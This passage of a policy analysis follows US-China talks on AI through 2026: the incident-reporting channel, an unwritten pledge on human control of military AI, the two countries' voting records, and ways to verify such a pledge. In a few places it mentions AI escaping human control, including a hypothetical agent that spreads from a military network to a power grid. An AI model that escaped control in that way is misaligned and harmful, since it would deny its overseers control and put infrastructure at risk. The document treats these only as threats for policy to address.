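More broadly, the two governments promised to build, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also planned a Board of Trade to bargain over less sensitive goods. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that this left the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and military technology, "outside the room".

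The two governments also described the visit differently. Chinese accounts called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries, while the White House fact sheet did not mention it, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*. A subject that only one government mentions may still have been discussed, but the other government has not committed itself to anything on it.

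### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Officials also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, but they had already held talks in Geneva. It was the first under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted when the plan became known.

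On September 24, the morning of the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to ensure that AI develops "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

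Xi plainly wanted the audience to hear a difference, but Trump may still have been right about China's position. China has not accepted any limit on how powerful a model a company may build, and it may well want to keep it that way.

Both governments issued written statements at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements, which are nearly identical on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", planned the next session for November, and agreed on "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese government's English text uses "AI".

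The channel could help with the problem Xiao Qian described, in which an accident looks like an attack. If an American company's agent got loose in a Chinese bank's network, officials in Washington could tell Beijing what it was and how to stop it. But neither government has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report must contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Either government could therefore decide that an embarrassing incident did not qualify.

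It is also unclear whether the channel would reach the people who command forces. The Treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade did much of the preparation. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident involving a drone or a military network might fall under either arrangement, and officials could lose time deciding which to use.

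Three days after the visit, China's government said it was willing to keep talking, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Officials had planned talks on AI safety alongside the meeting. According to Thorbecke, Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. That was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI where it was. But Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

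The next day, Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account. He said both presidents accepted that people must always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

That agreement is known only from Bessent's interview, and Xinhua's official account of the meeting does not include it. Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries "should" guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal, and the sentence does not mention weapons or armies. Xinhua uses the word "agreed" for a different matter, drawing up an action plan for the countries' relationship.

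Bessent's account is still believable. China had written in its 2025 arms control paper that relevant weapons must be under human control, and the Pentagon already requires human judgment over the use of force. The two presidents could easily have agreed to a statement close to what both governments had already published. For the same reason, the agreement may not require either military to change anything.

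The missing text matters more than it would for a diplomatic courtesy. After Lima, an American who suspected China of breaking its word could cite a sentence Beijing had published, but the only evidence from Shenzhen is the recollection of the US Treasury secretary, who does not run the armed forces. Chinese officials could say that they had agreed to something narrower or had only discussed the matter.

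### Votes and signatures on military AI

A vote or a signature usually shows more than a speech, because a government has to accept or reject a particular text. Several texts since 2023 have dealt with military AI, none of them legally binding. Three came from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | United States | China |
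|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, December 2024 | For | For |
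| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States changed its position when its government changed. Under Biden it wrote the political declaration, which more than 50 countries endorsed, and asked others to follow its military's practices, such as testing AI systems and training the people who use them. It also backed a 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. Under Trump it voted against a later resolution on the subject, which 164 countries supported. The later text was somewhat more demanding, because it urged diplomats to finish the elements of a possible agreement, while the 2023 resolution mainly called for a report on countries' views.

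China was more consistent. It accepted the general call to action in 2023 and the UN resolution of 2024, both of which asked for little more than further discussion. It stayed out of the more detailed REAIM blueprint and the American declaration, and abstained in UN votes on autonomous weapons. It may have objected to endorsing rules that Washington wrote, but that does not explain the abstentions, since Xi says the rules should be made at the UN.

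About 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña conference endorsed its declaration. It affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. It also asked countries to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only where consistent with national security. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

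Nine months before Shenzhen, both governments had declined to endorse a written text on human responsibility for AI weapons. They may have disliked other parts of it, or not wanted to sign something that other countries drafted. But their refusal suggests that their unwritten agreement in November was easier to reach because it was short, vague and bilateral.

The United States and China have agreed much more easily on civilian AI. In 2024 each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. Both resolutions covered only non-military AI.

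### Words and acts

Trump told the UN on a Tuesday that he rejected international control of AI. By that Friday, his government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which his Treasury secretary had proposed in New York the weekend before. Roytburg takes this as early evidence that the administration's public statements and its actions in private talks "don't fully line up".

The contradiction is smaller than it looks. A hotline doesn't limit what OpenAI or Google may build, and no international body would run it. Trump can therefore oppose regulation and still want to know quickly if a Chinese AI system has accidentally attacked an American hospital. "Joint guardrails" are harder to reconcile with leaving AI "exactly where it is", unless Trump means only the hotline and similar measures. He hasn't explained which guardrails he means.

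American actions have also been less friendly than the summits. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since the United States and the Soviet Union made arms agreements while they competed in almost everything else, although each of those agreements had a written text.

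China's words and actions conflict in a different way. Its leaders call for shared rules and more trust, but its restrictions on military information make it harder for anyone to see whether the PLA follows such rules. China also treats AI risk as a subject for cooperation in its foreign policy, yet in September 2026 it responded to American warnings by accusing the people who made them of spreading fear.

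Part of the explanation is that Chinese officials worry about different dangers. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. According to The Straits Times, Chen put the threat to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first, and cyberthreats second. The essay did not mention human extinction. A government with these concerns could sincerely want rules on AI and still think American executives were exaggerating.

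But Beijing doesn't dismiss all of the American warnings. Its safety framework from the same month discusses AI escaping human control, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI systems from development to use. Chinese companies have also begun to act. Writing about them on December 1, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. More recently, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outsiders. DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model.

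These steps are better evidence of concern than a speech, because they cost the companies money and, in Moonshot's case, made the product less useful. But they are all civilian, so they provide little evidence about the PLA, just as American safety reports provide little about the Pentagon.

The public statements are a poor guide to what either government will accept. A channel for incidents seemed unlikely from what Trump said in September, and China signed less at the UN and REAIM than Xi's statements would lead one to expect.

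### Could anyone check the promise of human control?

Neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent described the agreement to CNBC in three ways that do not mean the same thing. He said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI would not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

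Some invented cases show how much depends on the choice.

| Case | Humans involved in "any" decision | No autonomy in "major" actions | Human involved in the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer launches 200 drones, which then choose their own targets | Broken | Probably broken | Kept |
| A ship's AI-controlled gun fires at an incoming missile by itself | Broken | Probably kept | Kept |
| An officer approves 100 targets chosen by AI in one minute | Kept | Kept | Kept |
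| An officer sends an AI agent into a military network, and it spreads by itself to a power grid | Broken | Depends on whether this is "major" | Kept |

The strictest wording is unrealistic, because warships already need defenses that react faster than people can. The loosest would allow almost anything once an officer had pressed a button. The middle wording seems closest to what the leaders probably meant, but it needs a definition of "major", which could depend on how many people an action might kill, what kind of target it hits, or whether it crosses a border. A rule based on deaths would miss many cyberattacks, and one based on borders would miss much of a war over Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China.

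"Involved" is just as vague, because it could cover all three of the arrangements that military writers usually distinguish. A person "in the loop" has to approve each attack before it happens. A person "on the loop" watches and can stop the system. A person "out of the loop" can neither approve attacks nor stop the system once it has started, but could still count as involved, since somebody always turns the system on. Even a person in the loop may approve whatever the screen shows, as the officer in the third case does.

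In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly, by five features: lethality, no human intervention during the entire task, no way to stop the weapon, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would allow a drone that picked its own targets but had an off switch. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met the whole definition. The American term "appropriate levels of human judgment" avoids this problem but lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

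Even with better definitions, compliance would be hard to observe. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a drone needs human permission to strike, and a software update can remove that requirement overnight. Outsiders could learn something from the pace of strikes in a war. If they counted 300 strikes in an hour and assumed that checking a target properly takes five minutes, the attacker would need at least 25 officers working continuously. If it clearly had fewer, some targets were checked hastily or not at all. But officers may have approved many targets days earlier, so a fast pace doesn't prove that a machine made the decisions.

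Records would be better evidence. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that countries keep sealed records of human control over their weapons. Each record would list who approved an attack, when, and what that person saw. The military would then use a mathematical function to turn the record into a short code, called a hash, and give the code to the other side. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but changing even one letter of the record would produce a different code. In a later dispute, the military could open the record, and the other side could confirm that nobody had altered it.

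This would catch a military that rewrote its records after a disaster, but not one that entered a false name at the start or kept no record of some attacks. Outsiders could compare the number of codes with the number of known strikes, but they could not do the same for secret cyber operations. Both governments would also have to actually open some records, and the Pentagon has not yet published its findings on Minab, even without a rival asking for them.

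The two governments could take easier steps that would not expose any weapon. Each could publish its definition of a major military action and say whether a person must approve it or only be able to stop it. They could give each other the names of the officials responsible and use the incident channel to report when a system acts without approval. Each could also invite the other's officers to watch an exercise in which a commander rejects an AI recommendation. The exercise can be staged for show, but each military would at least learn what the other means by control.

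The first step is to write the promise down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments then publish the same sentence in English and Chinese, Bessent's agreement will have got as far as the nuclear statement did in Lima.
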